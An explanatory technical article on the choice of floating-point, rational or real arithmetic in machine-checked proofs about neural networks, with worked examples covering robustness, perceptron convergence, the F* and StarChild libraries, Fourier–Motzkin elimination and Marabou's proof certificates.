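# Rational and real arithmetic in machine-checked proofs about neural networks

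## What does it mean to verify a neural network in a proof assistant?

To formally verify a neural network is to prove mathematically that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step of the proofs. Researchers have reasoned about neural networks in several well-known proof assistants, including Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Agda. Anyone doing this has to decide early which kind of number to use for the weights and signals. The program that runs a network uses floating-point numbers, exact computation uses rational numbers, and the mathematical theory of networks uses real numbers. A theorem about one kind does not automatically hold for another.

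### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, and then an activation function. The matrix W holds the layer's weights and the vector b its biases, so that entry i of z is

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The network is the composition of its layers, F(x) = Lₖ(… L₂(L₁(x)) …). *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) defines it this way for the theorem prover Imandra. The network maps a list of m numbers to a list of n numbers. In a classifier, each output is a score for one class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The weights and biases are constants after training.

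Without activation functions the layers would collapse into a single affine map. Three activation functions come up again and again:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
- softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

ReLU and sigmoid act on each entry separately. Softmax acts on the whole vector, usually after the last layer, and turns its entries into positive numbers that add up to 1.

A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two output scores:

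- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)
- y₁ = 2h₁
- y₂ = h₂ + 1/4

For the input (1, 1/2), the hidden neurons receive 1/2 and −1/2. ReLU keeps the first and replaces the second with 0, so the scores are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1/4, and the network outputs "class 1". All of these values are fractions. A softmax at the end would keep the ranking of the classes but turn the first score into 1/(1 + e^(−3/4)), roughly 0.68, which is irrational, so a computer can't write it exactly as a fraction.

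### Robustness

*Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) shows a handwritten "0" that a trained network classifies correctly. After a slight change to the image, the same network classifies it as a "3" with 92% confidence. The changed image is an adversarial example, and robustness is the property that rules out such inputs.

The usual definitions start from one input x̂ and the ε-ball around it, meaning all inputs x at distance at most ε. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, separate several conditions that go under the same name. Three of them matter most here, each required for every x in the ball:

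- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score in N(x).
- Standard robustness: ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ, for a chosen δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|, for a chosen L.

The small network shows how they relate. Let x̂ = (1, 1/2) and ε = 1/8, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The difference x₁ − x₂ starts at 1/2 and changes by at most 1/4, so h₁ stays between 1/4 and 3/4. The other hidden neuron's input stays between −3/4 and −1/4, so its output is 0. Therefore y₁ is at least 1/2 and y₂ is exactly 1/4, so class 1 has the higher score throughout the ball. This completely proves classification robustness using only comparisons of fractions. The same reasoning works for every ε below 3/16. At distance 3/16, the two scores tie at the point (13/16, 11/16).

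This network's scores change by at most 4 times the change in the input, so it is Lipschitz robust with L = 4. Standard robustness follows with δ = εL, which is 1/2 for ε = 1/8. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows the output to change by up to δ however close x is to x̂.

A Lipschitz constant L can also be used to prove that a classification is robust. The winning score can fall by at most Lε and the runner-up can rise by at most Lε, so the classification cannot change as long as 2Lε is smaller than the margin between them. Here the margin is 3/4, and the guaranteed radius is 3/32, half the true one. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) generalizes this condition to other distance measures. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls this kind of result "certification", where the method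 returns a safe radius instead of deciding whether a given radius is safe.

The definition of Lipschitz robustness above compares each x only with the centre of the ball. Lipschitz continuity compares every pair of points, which is a stronger demand. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) separates the two with a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. Around 0 it is Lipschitz robust with L = 1, yet it is not Lipschitz continuous on any ball around 0. (On the rational numbers alone, the same function is just x, and nothing is wrong with it.)

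Robustness is a security property because an attacker picks the input. Random noise seldom lands on the worst point of a ball in hundreds of dimensions, but an attacker can follow the network's gradient towards it. Casadio and colleagues therefore measure three things separately: whether the condition holds on the entire ball, whether an attack finds a violation, and how often a random user would meet one. Random sampling was nearly useless as a warning, putting standard robustness at 100% and a variant of classification robustness above 98%. Yet Marabou, an automatic solver for neural networks, confirmed standard robustness for only 0.5% of test images on one ordinarily trained network and for none on another. Training for Lipschitz robustness raised those figures to 100% and 97%. No network satisfied the Lipschitz condition itself on any image, but that result depends on the L used in the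 test, since every ReLU network has some Lipschitz constant.

### Proof assistants, kernels and solvers

A user of a proof assistant defines the objects, states a theorem and builds a proof, mostly by calling tactics, which are small programs that carry out common proof steps. According to the Rocq Prover manual, the tactics assemble a proof term, a formal object whose type corresponds to the theorem. The kernel then checks that the term has that type. A buggy tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Users need to trust only the kernel, so its developers try to keep it small.

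Isabelle and its relatives achieve the same goal differently. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the programming language protects a data type of theorems, and the rules of inference are the only way to create a value of that type, so the system doesn't need to store proof objects.

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The Lean kernel accepted it because of a missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix an hour after receiving a small example of the bug. An out-of-date copy of an independent checker had also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Paulson takes this as evidence against the value of second checkers, while de Moura replies in effect that the proof needed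 two separate bugs to pass both. Lean has since shipped with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them has a machine-checked proof of consistency, though that proof assumes set theory is consistent. For theorems about neural networks, a kernel bug is now a much smaller concern than a mistake in the theorem's statement.

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement but that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that statement, so the mistake would become apparent. A mistake that leaves the statement true is harder to notice. For example, the kernel will accept a proof that a network is robust over the rational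 numbers even if its author describes the result as robustness for all real inputs. People have to read the statement to check which kind of number it uses.

Unlike a proof assistant, an automatic solver takes one network and one condition and searches without human help until it proves the condition, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. This suits robustness questions, but the search can be very long because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that *Lipschitz Thinking* credits to Katz and colleagues. Solvers also limit what a question may contain. Casadio and colleagues had to replace the softmax in their networks with a function that cuts scores off at −100 and 100, because tools such as Marabou could not handle softmax.

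### One network or all networks of a kind

A solver checks a property of a particular network with particular weights. Desmartin and colleagues call this a reachability property, meaning that if the network's inputs satisfy one condition, its outputs satisfy another. They contrast it with structural properties, where any network that satisfies one condition also satisfies a second.

A simple structural theorem is that a ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output. The proof is by induction on the layers. Non-negative weighted sums and ReLU both preserve order, and so does any composition of layers that preserve it. The same proof works for networks of any size. Desmartin and colleagues prove a monotonicity property by induction in Imandra, but note that useful structural properties are hard to find. A proof assistant can also state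 reachability properties, but then it has to represent and evaluate the actual weights, which becomes slow for networks of realistic size.

The two sorts of theorem can work together. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The network reads the car's position from the current and the previous sensor measurement, s₁ and s₂, and returns a change of velocity. The car should never leave the road, provided the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. Their proof has two halves:

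- Every controller f satisfying |f(s₁, s₂) + 2s₁ − s₂| < 1.25, whenever both measurements lie between −3.25 and 3.25, keeps the car on the road forever.
- The trained network satisfies that inequality.

The first half quantifies over all functions f and needs induction over time, so it should be proved in a proof assistant. Marabou establishes the second half. Its answer enters Rocq as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and enters Isabelle as an explicit assumption. The kernel never checks the solver's work, so anyone who relies on the final theorem trusts Marabou and the software that connects it to the proof assistant.

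### Three kinds of number

A floating-point number occupies a fixed number of bits. In the common 32-bit format, it is roughly a whole number of up to 24 bits times a power of two. No such number equals 1/10, and the nearest is 13421773/2²⁷, or about 0.1000000015. Most arithmetic results also need rounding, so a guarantee proved for exact numbers may fail in the running program.

A rational number is a ratio of two integers. A program can add, multiply, divide (except by zero), and compare rational numbers exactly. Every finite floating-point number is rational, so the stored weights of a trained network convert to fractions without loss. Arithmetic on these fractions is exact, whereas the network's floating-point operations can round their results.

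The real numbers are all the points on the number line, including irrational numbers such as √2 and e. Unlike the rationals, they are complete, meaning every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound among the reals. Most real numbers have no finite description, so a program cannot store and compare them the way it does fractions.

To see that the rationals are not complete, take the set S of positive rationals whose square is less than 2. It contains 1, and 2 is an upper bound. Suppose a rational number s were its least upper bound. Then s² cannot equal 2: if p/q were a fraction in lowest terms with p² = 2q², then p would be even, which would make q even as well, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms. Now let

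t = (2s + 2)/(s + 2).

The number t is again a positive rational, and it satisfies t − s = (2 − s²)/(s + 2) and t² − 2 = 2(s² − 2)/(s + 2)². If s² < 2, then t is larger than s and still belongs to S, so s is not an upper bound. If s² > 2, then t is smaller than s and is still an upper bound, so s is not the least. Either case contradicts the choice of s, so S has no least upper bound in the rationals. In the real numbers, its least upper bound is √2.

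Ordinary questions about networks can have irrational answers. For Euclidean distance, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* gives a safe radius of √2/(2L) times the margin, which is irrational whenever L is rational and the margin is a nonzero rational. A slightly smaller rational radius is also safe and can be used instead. Much of calculus has no such easy substitute, because its central theorems depend on the completeness of the reals.

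Existing tools represent a network's numbers differently. Daggitt and colleagues write the car's specification once, with inputs and outputs of type "Real". Their translation to Rocq turns these into real numbers from a library of proved analysis. Their translation to Agda turns them into rationals, because Agda's standard library has no standard definition of the reals. The deployed controller would normally compute in floating point, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) aims to close the gap between such proofs and the program that runs, using Lean. "The network" could therefore mean a program that rounds, a function on the rationals, or a function on the reals, and we need to decide which of these a formal proof should be about.

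## Why did early formalisations use rational numbers?

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups of researchers defined artificial or biological neurons in Rocq, all with rational weights. Rocq's standard library had real numbers at the time, but it introduced them through axioms, which state the laws of addition, multiplication and comparison but give no procedure for computing the results. Researchers could therefore use Rocq to prove theorems about a neuron with real weights, but not to compute its output. With rational weights they could do both, and the early proofs needed little beyond sums, products and comparisons, which rational numbers support.

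### Training a perceptron

A perceptron is a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. It computes w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt's training method from 1957 goes through a list of labelled examples. Whenever the perceptron misclassifies an example, the method adds the example to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracts it if its label is −1. Each example has an extra first entry of 1 so that w₀ changes too. Training ends after a full pass without mistakes.

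Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, wrote this method as a Rocq program and proved that it ends whenever the examples are linearly separable, meaning some perceptron classifies them all correctly. They also proved that any weights it returns classify every example correctly. Unlike the rule above, their program also counts a result of exactly 0 as a mistake. They list the switch from real to rational weights among three "small changes" to the textbook algorithm. Their proof uses no axioms.

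The proof works by counting corrections to the weights. Suppose the weights start at zero. Let x be an example with its extra 1, and let l be its label. Let w\* be weights that classify every example correctly. Then a, the smallest value of l(w\*·x) over all the examples, is positive.

- Each correction adds lx to w, which raises w\*·w by at least a. After k corrections, w\*·w ≥ ak. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w\*·w)² ≤ ‖w\*‖²‖w‖², then gives ‖w‖² ≥ a²k²/‖w\*‖².
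- A correction happens only when l(w·x) ≤ 0, so it raises ‖w‖² by at most ‖x‖². If M is the largest ‖x‖² among the examples, then ‖w‖² ≤ Mk.

Together these give k ≤ M‖w\*‖²/a², so the number of corrections k is finite. The argument uses only squared lengths, so it avoids the square root in a vector's length, which is often irrational.

The logical connective "and" is a small test case with four examples: (1, 1) with label +1, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) with label −1. The weights w\* = (−3, 2, 2) separate them with a = 1 and ‖w\*‖² = 17, and M is 3, so training makes at most 51 corrections. If the Rocq program processes the examples in the order given, it makes 22 corrections and stops with the weights (−4, 2, 3).

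The theorem requires a rational w\*, but this loses no generality. If real weights separate finitely many rational points, a small enough change makes the weights rational while keeping every point on the correct side. Using real numbers would not have extended the theorem to the sigmoid either, because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, training a perceptron with a sigmoid output may fail to converge.

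To run the program at a useful speed, Murphy and colleagues translated it automatically from Rocq into Haskell. An optimised translation also replaced Rocq's rational numbers and vectors with Haskell's fractions and lists, so a user has to trust Haskell's implementation of them. They compared both translations with ordinary C++ programs on two datasets. One describes 150 iris flowers by 4 measurements each. The other has 208 sonar readings of metal cylinders and rocks, with 60 measurements each.

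| Program | Irises | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, basic translation | 0.049 s | 95.4 h |
| Rocq, optimised translation | 0.027 s | 2.14 h |
| C++ with rational numbers | 0.039 s | 6.56 h |
| C++ with floating-point numbers | 0.021 s | 48.8 s |
| Rocq checker applied to the floating-point result | 0.027 s | 0.295 s |

Training on the sonar data took 275,227 passes. The optimised Rocq program was three times as fast as C++ with rational numbers and about 160 times slower than C++ with floating-point numbers, so most of the slowdown comes from exact arithmetic rather than from Rocq. Rounding errors left the floating-point program with weights that misclassified 2 of the 208 readings. On randomly generated problems with 50 examples, it typically misclassified about 60%.

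The last row of the table shows a compromise in which an untrusted floating-point program does the training, and a small program proved correct in Rocq checks the resulting weights with exact arithmetic. If the check succeeds, the weights separate the data, however they were produced. But nothing guarantees that the training ends. Proving that it ends would not have been easy, because Murphy and colleagues knew of no convergence proof, even on paper, that allows for rounding.

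### Spiking neurons

Bahrami, De Maria and Felty (2018), in *Modelling and Verifying Dynamic Properties of Biological Neural Networks in Coq*, studied a simplified model of neurons in the brain, called leaky integrate-and-fire. At each time step, every input xᵢ is either 1 (a spike) or 0. The neuron has weights wᵢ between −1 and 1, a positive threshold τ and a leak factor r between 0 and 1, all of them rational. Its potential p starts at 0 and then follows the rule

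- p(t) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(t) if p(t−1) ≥ τ,
- p(t) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(t) + r·p(t−1) if p(t−1) < τ.

The neuron fires at time t if p(t) ≥ τ. The top line of the rule resets the neuron after it fires, and the bottom line lets it keep part of its old potential.

Take one input with weight 3/5, a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 1/2. If a spike arrives at every step, the potential goes 3/5, 9/10, 21/20. The neuron fires at the third step and starts again from 3/5. It can never fire twice in a row, because just after firing its potential is either 0 or 3/5, both below the threshold. Bahrami and colleagues proved this for every single-input neuron whose weight is below its threshold. They also proved that:

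- a neuron whose one weight is at least the threshold copies its input with a delay of one step;
- a chain of n such neurons delays the input by n steps;
- a neuron whose one weight is negative never fires.

Earlier work had used automatic tools called model checkers to confirm properties like these, but only for particular parameter ranges and for inputs of limited length. Proofs by induction in Rocq cover inputs of every length.

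Rational numbers fit this model because time moves in discrete steps. In continuous time, the potential decays exponentially and is described by a differential equation, so the proofs would have needed real analysis. Multiplying the potential by r once per step avoids both the exponential and the differential equation. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Coq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to small circuits of neurons.

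### A perceptron that Rocq would not evaluate

Komendantskaya and colleagues borrowed this definition of a neuron for a paper about teaching verification to AI students. They trained a perceptron for "and" in Python and got

−0.18375655 + 0.19388244·A + 0.19471828·B,

with output 1 if the value is at least 0, and output 0 otherwise. They first tried to check it with Z3, an automatic solver for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic (an SMT solver). Z3 generated points from a finite grid, and Python ran the perceptron on each one. This amounts to testing unless someone proves by hand that the grid is fine enough. Passing numbers between the two programs was also fragile. When they asked Z3 for ten decimal places, it returned "0.9500000000?", with a question mark to show that digits were missing, and Python couldn't read it as a number.

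They defined the perceptron inside Rocq, which removed the need for conversions. They chose rational numbers because of the "complications" of real numbers in Rocq, and rounded both weights and the bias to 2/10. The neuron uses the bias as a threshold for the weighted sum. They warned, however, that rational numbers are "not a feasible substitute for real numbers in the long run", because many learning algorithms rely on differentiable functions. They also found that Rocq did not compute the perceptron's output, and concluded that interactive provers are largely unusable for checking the robustness of individual networks.

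The kind of number, evaluation and automation are separate matters here. The computation failed because Rocq never replaced the name `Perceptron` with its definition, not because of rational arithmetic. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 2/10 + 2/10 = 4/10, which is at least the threshold of 2/10, so the output should be 1. Rocq instead printed a few hundred lines of unfinished calculation. An early step should have read the threshold from `Perceptron`, but Rocq could not complete it without the definition.

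The cause is that the paper declares the perceptron as a lemma whose proof ends with `Qed`. This command makes a constant opaque, which means that Rocq keeps its type but stops unfolding its content. That makes sense for a theorem, where only the existence of a proof matters, but a perceptron's content is its weights, which every calculation needs. If the declaration ends with `Defined` instead, or is an ordinary definition, the weights stay visible and the output evaluates to 1. The lemma stating this output, which the paper called infeasible, then follows by evaluation. The calculation would have stalled in the same place with integer weights.

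The talk slides *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses* (Komendantskaya, 2019) come close to this diagnosis. They list the perceptron's "not opaque" definition as an advantage of another language, F\*.

### The same perceptron in F\*

F\* is a programming language whose types can carry logical conditions, which it sends to Z3 to prove. Its real numbers correspond to Z3's. Komendantskaya and colleagues redefined the perceptron in F\* with weights 0.194 and 0.195 and threshold 0.184, and presented this as a more precise encoding than the one in Rocq. The extra precision comes only from keeping more digits. All three numbers are rational, and Rocq could have stored 194/1000 as easily as 2/10.

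They then stated a robustness property: if both inputs are within 0.3 of 1, the output is 1. Z3 proved it without help. A proof by hand is short too. Both weights are positive, so the weighted sum is smallest when both inputs are 0.7, and there it equals

0.7 × (0.194 + 0.195) = 0.2723,

which is more than 0.184. The slides print a version for all inputs of at least 0.5, where the smallest sum is 0.1945, still large enough. The proof multiplies inequalities by positive constants and adds them up, which works for rational and real inputs alike. Completeness plays no part in it.

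The Rocq version had a different obstacle, which the paper does not discuss. Its inputs were natural numbers, so it could not represent an input of 0.7, and the program added a weight whenever the matching input was not 0. The property can be stated if the inputs are rational and the program uses multiplication instead of that test. Rocq's `lra` tactic proves linear inequalities over both the rationals and the reals. Beyond this, F\* offered convenience, since the user states the property and Z3 proves it. However, F\* trusts Z3's answer, whereas `lra` constructs a proof for the kernel to check.

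F\* didn't solve the evaluation problem either. Komendantskaya writes in the slides that "Computing is still hard!" and shows F\* rejecting a lemma about the output for the input (1, 1). The error message reports a type mismatch, so real numbers didn't cause this failure.

All three versions of the perceptron compute "or" instead of "and", and changing the number type would not fix this. For the input (1, 0), they all output 1. The Python version computes 0.19388244 − 0.18375655, which is positive, the Rocq version compares 2/10 with 2/10, and the F\* version compares 0.194 with 0.184. The robustness property does not rule out this mistake because it covers only inputs where both values are near 1, and "and" and "or" agree there. The paper also mentions −0.9 + 0.5A + 0.5B as a suitable solution. It does compute "and", but it fails the robustness property because its value at (0.7, 0.7) is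 −0.2.

The remark about differentiable functions still holds, although the paper's examples do not test it. Every neuron in them has a threshold, and they involve no derivatives. But sigmoid(z) is irrational for every rational z except 0, so a network with sigmoid neurons does not map rational inputs to rational outputs. Reasoning about gradients also requires calculus, which depends on the completeness of the real numbers. MLCert, a larger Rocq development from 2019, also avoided real numbers, by treating floating-point weights as strings of bits. A Rocq formalisation from 2023, however, defined its networks over the reals.

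### How the F\* work handled the sigmoid

In *Neural networks, secure by construction*, Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) turned the F\* experiment into a library called StarChild, with a companion called Lazuli for the language Liquid Haskell. Both use refinement types, which are types with a condition attached, such as "integers greater than five". Robustness can also be expressed as a type, which a network has if it outputs 1 whenever both inputs are within ε of 1. The solver checks the type by proving that this condition holds.

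The slides for a talk by Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020) demonstrate this on −0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ with ε = 0.1. The property only just holds, because at (0.9, 0.9) the value is exactly 0, which counts as output 1. Exact arithmetic settles such borderline cases, and rational numbers would again have been enough.

A sigmoid is harder because its formula contains an exponential. *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020) explains that Z3 handles linear arithmetic well and multiplication less reliably, but does not support the exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions in common activation functions. The only solver its authors knew of that supported them was MetiTarski, which comes with a warning that there is "very little hope" beyond four or five variables. They instead replace the activation function with a piecewise-linear one,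 during or after training, citing Kokke and colleagues for the method. The slides accordingly put "non-linear" in quotation marks when listing the activation functions the library supports.

An example in the *StarChild* documentation shows what such a replacement does to a theorem. It uses an "and" network with a single neuron, which the code labels `Sigmoid`. Both weights are 228300/13 and the bias is −337910/13. The documentation asserts that the output is exactly 1 for the input (1, 1), although a true sigmoid never reaches 1. For this input, the sigmoid's argument is 9130, so its value falls short of 1 by roughly 10⁻³⁹⁶⁵, which is negligible in practice.

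Another assertion in the same example is further off. It requires the output to be exactly 0 whenever one input is within 0.24 of 0 and the other is within 0.24 of 1. At (0.24, 1.24), the neuron's argument is

(228300 × 1.48 − 337910)/13 = −2,

and sigmoid(−2) is about 0.119. The assertion is therefore false for the real sigmoid. It is true for the function max(0, min(1, z/4 + 1/2)), which follows the sigmoid's tangent at 0 and is cut off at 0 and 1. This function reaches 0 exactly at z = −2, which suggests that the library uses it or something very close to it. It differs from the sigmoid by up to 0.119. For a classifier that only asks whether the output is above 1/2, the replacement changes nothing, because both functions cross 1/2 at z = 0. A theorem about the output's value does not carry over without an allowance for the difference.

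Although Komendantskaya and colleagues had wanted real numbers to support differentiable functions, the library that followed replaced the sigmoid with a function that is not differentiable everywhere. With rational weights, such a network maps rational inputs to rational outputs, so using the type `real` adds little over a rational type.

Network size was the more pressing limit. A network for recognising handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, has 101,770 weights and biases. That is small by the standards of machine learning, but Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz expected it to be too large for any SMT solver. Kokke and colleagues also report that SMT solvers do not scale to the sizes that network verification requires. StarChild came with two example networks trained on pictures of clothing, and F\* could not handle the larger one.

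Automation could also determine which kind of number a formalisation used. In *Neural Networks in Imandra*, Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya (2022) stored matrices as lists and found that Imandra's usual proof search never finished on robustness questions. Imandra's built-in solver was better suited to these questions but did not support real arithmetic, so they converted the networks' weights to integers.

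## When is rational arithmetic enough?

The robustness proof for the perceptron in the last section only combined linear inequalities, so it worked equally well for rational and real inputs. The same is true of linear properties of any ReLU network with rational weights, because a finite system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a real solution exactly when it has a rational one.

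### Eliminating one variable at a time

Fourier–Motzkin elimination proves this. It starts with a finite system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients in the variables x₁, …, xₙ, with each equation written as two inequalities. To eliminate xₙ, it solves each inequality containing xₙ for that variable, which gives either a lower bound, ℓ ≤ xₙ, or an upper bound, xₙ ≤ u, where ℓ and u are linear expressions in the other variables. It then replaces these bounds with the inequalities ℓ ≤ u, one for every pair of a lower and an upper bound, and keeps the inequalities that did not contain xₙ.

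Every solution of the old system satisfies the new one. Conversely, if some values of the other variables satisfy the new system, then the largest lower bound on xₙ is no greater than the smallest upper bound, so there is room for xₙ between them. If those values are rational, both bounds are rational too, and xₙ can be their midpoint. (If xₙ has bounds on one side only, any rational number beyond them will do.)

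After n eliminations, only comparisons between rational constants remain, such as 0 ≤ 5/3. If all of them are true, working backwards produces a rational solution. If any is false, the system has no rational or real solution. The only change needed for strict inequalities is that a pair of bounds gives ℓ < u if either bound is strict.

For example, take the constraints y ≥ 1/2, x ≥ y + 1 and x ≤ 4 − 2y. Eliminating x gives y + 1 ≤ 4 − 2y, or y ≤ 1. Eliminating y then gives 1/2 ≤ 1, which is true. Working backwards, we can choose y = 3/4. Then x must lie between 7/4 and 5/2, and we can choose the midpoint, x = 17/8.

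Fourier–Motzkin elimination is too slow for large problems, because eliminating one variable can turn m inequalities into m²/4. Solvers usually use the simplex algorithm instead.

### Splitting a ReLU network into linear cases

A ReLU neuron with input s and output z is either active, with s ≥ 0 and z = s, or inactive, with s ≤ 0 and z = 0. An activation pattern assigns one of these states to each neuron, so a network with N ReLU neurons has 2ᴺ patterns. With the pattern fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes the network as a finite union of polyhedra, one for each pattern, and shows that the output is an affine function of the input on each pattern's region.

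A property of the form "if the input satisfies these linear inequalities, then the output satisfies that one" fails if it has a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but violates the conclusion. For each pattern, the counterexamples are the solutions of a finite linear system. If the weights and the property's constants are rational, the system's coefficients are too, so any such system with a real solution also has a rational one. The property then holds for all real inputs exactly when it holds for all rational inputs.

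This covers classification robustness when distance means the largest change in any coordinate, Lipschitz robustness for a fixed rational L, and the inequality required of the car's controller. If the controller is a ReLU network, stating that inequality over the rationals in Agda is no weaker than stating it over the reals in Rocq.

The splitting can be machine-checked. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) proves the correctness of a procedure that turns a network into one piecewise affine function. The procedure combines each piece of one layer with each piece of the next. If the first piece computes Mx + b and the second applies only where c·y ≤ d, then the combined piece applies only where (cM)·x ≤ d − c·b. Neighbouring pieces share their boundaries, so every function comes with a proof that its pieces agree wherever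 they overlap. These steps use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Aleksandrov and Völlinger nevertheless used real numbers because they wanted to reason about gradients with a real analysis library.

### Refuting a counterexample with multipliers

Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x), and consider the claim that f(x) ≤ 2/3 for every x in [0, 1]. The two neurons have four possible activation patterns. Their inputs are negatives of each other, so the neurons can both be active or both be inactive only at x = 1/3. The other two patterns already include that point, so only two cases remain.

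Write y for f(x). A counterexample would need y > 2/3, or −y < −2/3. In each case, adding three inequalities gives a contradiction:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 1/3, so y = x − 1/3 | y − x ≤ −1/3, x ≤ 1, −y < −2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 < 0 |
| x ≤ 1/3, so y = 1/3 − x | y + x ≤ 1/3, −x ≤ 0, −y < −2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 < −1/3 |

The claim is therefore true for all real x in the interval, although the proof contains only fractions. The first contradiction has no slack because f(1) is exactly 2/3.

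Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers always exist. For a system Av ≤ b, it states that there is no solution v exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ such that

- no entry of λ is negative,
- λᵀA = 0, so all the variables cancel, and
- λᵀb < 0, so what remains is a false inequality, 0 ≤ a negative number.

Fourier–Motzkin elimination shows why. Each new inequality ℓ ≤ u is a sum of positive multiples of two earlier ones, so the final false comparison is a non-negative combination of the original inequalities. If A and b are rational, the multipliers can be rational too. Gokavarapu also proves that a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers.

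Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes one pass through the three conditions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the checking time as linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The multipliers therefore serve as a certificate that a simple program can check without trusting the program that found them.

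The three conditions above apply to systems without strict inequalities. To use them on the violation z₁ + z₂ > 1/2, Gokavarapu replaces it with z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12. Refuting this replacement proves a slightly weaker claim than the original. To prove the original claim exactly, one can use multipliers that derive it directly instead of refuting its negation.

Such a derivation can sometimes avoid splitting into cases. If a neuron's input s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then its output z lies on or below the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph:

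z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the first neuron's input lies between −1/3 and 2/3, and the second's between −2/3 and 1/3. This gives

- z₁ − (2/3)x ≤ 0,
- z₂ + (1/3)x ≤ 1/3,
- x ≤ 1.

Adding these inequalities with multipliers 1, 1 and 1/3 gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2/3, which is the claim. The straight line overestimates the ReLU between its ends, so for other networks this method may fail to prove a true claim, and the solver must then split into cases.

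### How Marabou produces certificates

When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network. An answer of "no counterexample exists" is harder to check, and solvers do get it wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong answers of this kind from several solvers, including Z3. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write certificates and build checkers, proved correct, for those certificates. For linear arithmetic, a certificate contains one rational multiplier per inequality.

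*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) had already added certificates to Marabou. Marabou represents a question about a network as a set of linear equations, upper and lower bounds on every variable, and ReLU constraints. It runs the simplex algorithm on the linear part. If that doesn't settle the question, it picks a ReLU and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. The certificate is a tree with the same splits, and each leaf normally holds a list of multipliers for the equations.

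These multipliers may be negative, since an equation stays true when multiplied by any number. The checker adds the multiplied equations to get a single equation with 0 on one side. It then computes the largest value the other side can take within the bounds, using each variable's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. If this value is below 0, the case is impossible.

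One of their examples has two ReLU neurons in a row:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₂

The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Marabou's tree has three leaves:

- If the first neuron is inactive, then b₁ ≤ 0. Multiplying the equation for b₁ by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, but the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
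- If the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, then f₂ = 0, which contradicts f₂ ≥ 0.25. This leaf only needs to name the variable f₂.
- If both are active, then b₂ ≥ 0. Combining the equations gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, but the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

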